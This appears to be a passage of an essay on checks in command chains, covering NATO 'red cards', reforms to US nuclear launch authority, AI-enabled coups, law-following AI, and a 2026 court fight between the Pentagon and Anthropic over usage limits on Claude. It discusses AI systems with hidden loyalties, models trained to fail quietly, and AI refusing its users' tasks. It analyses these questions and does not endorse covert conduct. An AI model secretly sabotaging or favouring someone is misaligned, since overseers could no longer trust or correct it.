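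Countries that lend troops to a coalition usually keep ultimate command of them. If the coalition's commander gives an order that a government might not accept, that country's senior officer can play a "red card" and refer the order home. According to The Spectator, Jackson "did not exactly refuse the order" but told Clark that the French, then the Americans and finally the British were playing their red cards.

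Clark then asked an American admiral, James Ellis, for helicopters, and Ellis referred the request to Washington. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, talked to his British counterpart, and they decided not to support Clark's plan. The Independent, citing Newsweek, says Clark and Jackson both sought political backing, but only Jackson got it.

Replacing Jackson would not have helped Clark, because another British general would have had the same instructions from London. Jackson also met the other conditions for an effective veto. He was close enough to judge the situation for himself, and there was time for phone calls because nobody was shooting yet. The procedure he used was accepted and unlikely to end his career.

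The objection to red cards is that they divide authority. An alliance may move too slowly if any member can hold back its troops, and an enemy can concentrate on frightening the most reluctant member. The delay at Pristina did little harm, partly because neighbouring countries refused to let Russian transport planes cross their airspace. But governments would lend fewer troops if they could not withhold them from operations they opposed, so a coalition without red cards might be faster but smaller.

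American missile officers serve under a single government, so they can't use a red card, which requires a second one. Reformers have therefore looked for a second authority within the US government.

### Certification before a first strike

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) distinguishes between answering an attack and starting a nuclear war without good cause, and proposes a check only on the second. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' summary, the secretary of defence and the attorney general would have to certify that a first-use order was valid and legal. If the United States were under attack, the president could order retaliation without their certification.

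A certification rule would change the position of everyone further down the chain of command, because an officer who held back an uncertified order would be following procedure. Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021 had to improvise their checks on the president, and officers had no duty to cooperate with them.

Proposals to limit the US president's authority to launch nuclear weapons vary in strictness. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, an article that argues against such limits, describes bills in Congress that would bar a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and explicitly authorised nuclear use. The Arms Control Association lists a plan to require agreement from the vice president and the speaker of the House, and another to require only that the president consult advisers. The second plan would give the advisers time and information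 but no power to stop a strike.

Critics have three main worries about certification:

- It could cause delay if an enemy were about to strike but had not yet done so, or if one of the two officials were out of reach.
- It would divide an authority that presidents have held alone since the 1940s. Even Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* counts it as a virtue of the present system that it keeps the decision away from the military.
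- Allies depend on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war. An enemy might discount that threat if two more people had to agree.

The second worry has a fairly strong answer, because both officials are civilians whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The third worry is harder to dismiss, but a president with a good case for nuclear use should be able to persuade two people he chose.

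The plan's main weakness is that it offers much less protection if the president can replace officials who refuse. Suppose there is a 30% chance that any given official would certify a reckless strike. If two officials decide independently, there is a 9% chance that both will certify it. But if the president can dismiss anyone who refuses and ask an acting successor, up to three people for each post, the chance of getting a signature for a given post rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the chance of getting both signatures rises to 43%.

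A president can get around an attorney general's refusal by turning to a subordinate, as Richard Nixon did in October 1973 when he wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. His attorney general resigned rather than do it, the deputy also refused, and the next man in line carried out the order the same evening. A law that requires the attorney general to certify a strike as legal could make this harder if it barred acting officials from signing the certificate. The attorney general would still not be independent, and the certificate would not address whether the strike is wise.

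### Longer decision time

Certification would not help with a false alarm, because the president would believe the country was under attack. To address false alarms, reformers want the United States to give up launch on warning. By Blair's timeline, waiting for the first explosions would give the president at least ten more minutes.

A president could resolve to wait, but he or his successor could decide otherwise during an alarm, and the checklists for a quick launch would still be available. The military could remove those options from its plans and exercises. It could also make a quick launch physically impossible by taking missiles off alert, as George H. W. Bush did with 450 older Minuteman missiles in 1991.

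Physical changes are the hardest to reverse in a panic, but the objection that waiting weakens deterrence applies most strongly to them, because the missiles would still be in their silos when the enemy's warheads arrived. If both countries had taken their missiles off alert, each might race to put them back on alert in a crisis, which could look like preparation for an attack.

The usual reply is that submarines carry more than half of the deployed American warheads and would survive an attack. This is convincing if the president or a successor can still reach them, so a country that gives up launch on warning needs to spend more on communications and on protecting its chain of succession. A president who waits could also have hours to get retaliation certified, so the certification exemption for an attack would matter less.

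### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for ways a nuclear force could act by mistake or without authority, and recommends repairs. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led an American review in the early 1990s. Its recommendations led to the coded locks that the Pentagon finished fitting to submarine missiles in 1997. Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group, campaigns for such reviews and wants other nuclear states to hold their own that consider cyberattacks and AI.

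A review could check whether the people who are supposed to stop a launch have the time and information to do it, although the review itself doesn't stop any particular launch. An officer's rejection rate is a poor measure of whether he catches an AI system's mistakes, so reviewers could plant known mistakes among the system's recommendations and count how many he finds. If he caught 80 of 100, his true detection rate would probably lie between about 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful officer from one who approves everything.

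Planting false data as a test has its own dangers. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live display, so any such test would need equipment with no connection to the real warning system. Reviewers also have to keep their findings from enemies, and therefore from the public, and a government can easily ignore a secret report. Sending the report to a committee of Congress would reduce that problem if the members had enough technical help to understand it.

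### Replacing soldiers with obedient machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove a check that did not come from any review. Somebody who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out decrees and technicians to keep things running. Any of them may refuse, and the fear that many will refuse can be enough to prevent an attempt. If AI systems could do all this work and obeyed only the person seizing power, that person would hardly need to persuade anyone.

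Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the three researchers' report, focuses on AI more capable than today's, which would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt a coup using such systems. AI workers could be openly loyal to one of them, or have a hidden loyalty that is difficult to detect. A small group could also keep the most dangerous capabilities to itself.

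Human soldiers are an unreliable check. Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing in 1989, but it went in without him. In Moscow in August 1991, elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal seems to work when it spreads, and it could not begin in an army of obedient machines.

One response is to build machines that can refuse. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that comply with important laws even when the person in charge tells them not to, as a decent employee would. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would obey illegal orders, and think the case for law-following systems is particularly strong in government, where an agent might use the state's power.

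A law-following system would have difficulty deciding what the law is. If it accepted the Justice Department's opinion as final, the executive could authorise almost anything by first writing a memo. If it relied on its own reading, the company that trained it would, through its training methods, settle questions that belong to the courts. A system that refused only clear crimes, such as firing on peaceful protesters, would avoid most of this problem but would carry out many orders of doubtful legality. Military law leaves soldiers in a similar position.

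Anthropic, an American AI company, has published a constitution describing how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. The document makes much the same argument as Davidson and his colleagues. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude is to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts and voters, and acts openly. Claude may decline to take part, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. The constitution covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

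An AI model that refuses can stop only its own part of the work. Its information may come entirely from the user, who can lie. It has no career to lose, but whether its refusal stands depends largely on the people who control its training, who can remove the refusal or switch to a model that obeys.

Copies of a model also tend to refuse together. If 1,000 soldiers each had a 30% chance of refusing an order, about 300 would refuse and the rest might still carry it out. If 1,000 copies of one model received the same order in the same words, nearly all might refuse or nearly all might obey. A correct refusal would then be much more powerful than a scattered mutiny, but a mistaken one could stop a whole force at once, which armies have good reason to fear.

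### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This fear was part of a dispute in 2026 over who may set limits on military AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

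Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He said the company was describing its product's failings, not second-guessing military operations, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the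 company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk in early March.

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave more specific reasons. He feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation. He also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission during an operation, and Hegseth's word "veto" would be fair.

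The evidence about the software gives Michael less support. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The usage policy was purely contractual. Within a week, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and wrote instead about the risk of future updates. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

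By the four conditions, Anthropic had almost no veto over a particular operation. It lacked the means to intervene and the information to know when it should. It had time before signing a contract, and it was willing to accept the consequences, which it expected to include losing billions of dollars in revenue. But the Pentagon could replace it, and OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Hegseth's order. By refusing to sell, Anthropic withdrew only its own contribution, much as Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos.

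Lin ruled for Anthropic on the designation on 27 August, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the legal difference, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the opinions.

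| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law in question | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's limits | Contract terms it had no technical means to enforce | Restrictions it could build in by training |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism of the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Pentagon may keep excluding Claude |

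Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some tasks from government users. In one case Lin had discussed, a health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas stressed at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

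Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling let the defence secretary treat a contractor as a security threat for rejecting his terms.

The Pentagon's exclusion therefore remains in force, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures, including the ban on other federal agencies using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing was likely.

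### Elected governments and private suppliers

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" does not depend on who wins in court. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. A company also has commercial interests, and it may know little about the war where soldiers use its product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty that results when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A commander planning to use Claude against incoming missiles needs to know beforehand whether it will work.

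One reply is that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Lin and Anthropic both accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Commanders can also plan around a published limit, but not around a phone call in the middle of an operation. The objection would be much stronger if one company made the only adequate model, or if all the leading companies imposed the same limits, because suppliers would then decide what the armed forces could do.

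The case against letting a company set limits on a military model would be even stronger if the limits were secret. A company that can train a model to refuse openly can probably also train it to fail quietly or to favour someone, which is the hidden loyalty that Davidson and his colleagues fear. The Pentagon needs to test for this regardless of the terms of its contracts. Requiring models to obey every lawful order would not solve the problem, because the executive would control the machines and would also decide, at least initially, what is lawful.

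Congress could settle part of the dispute by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. The limits would then apply to every supplier, and elected representatives would have chosen them. Officers and companies that refused a prohibited use could cite a statute instead of their own judgement. That would give them backing similar to what London gave Jackson, though a court might take months to confirm it.
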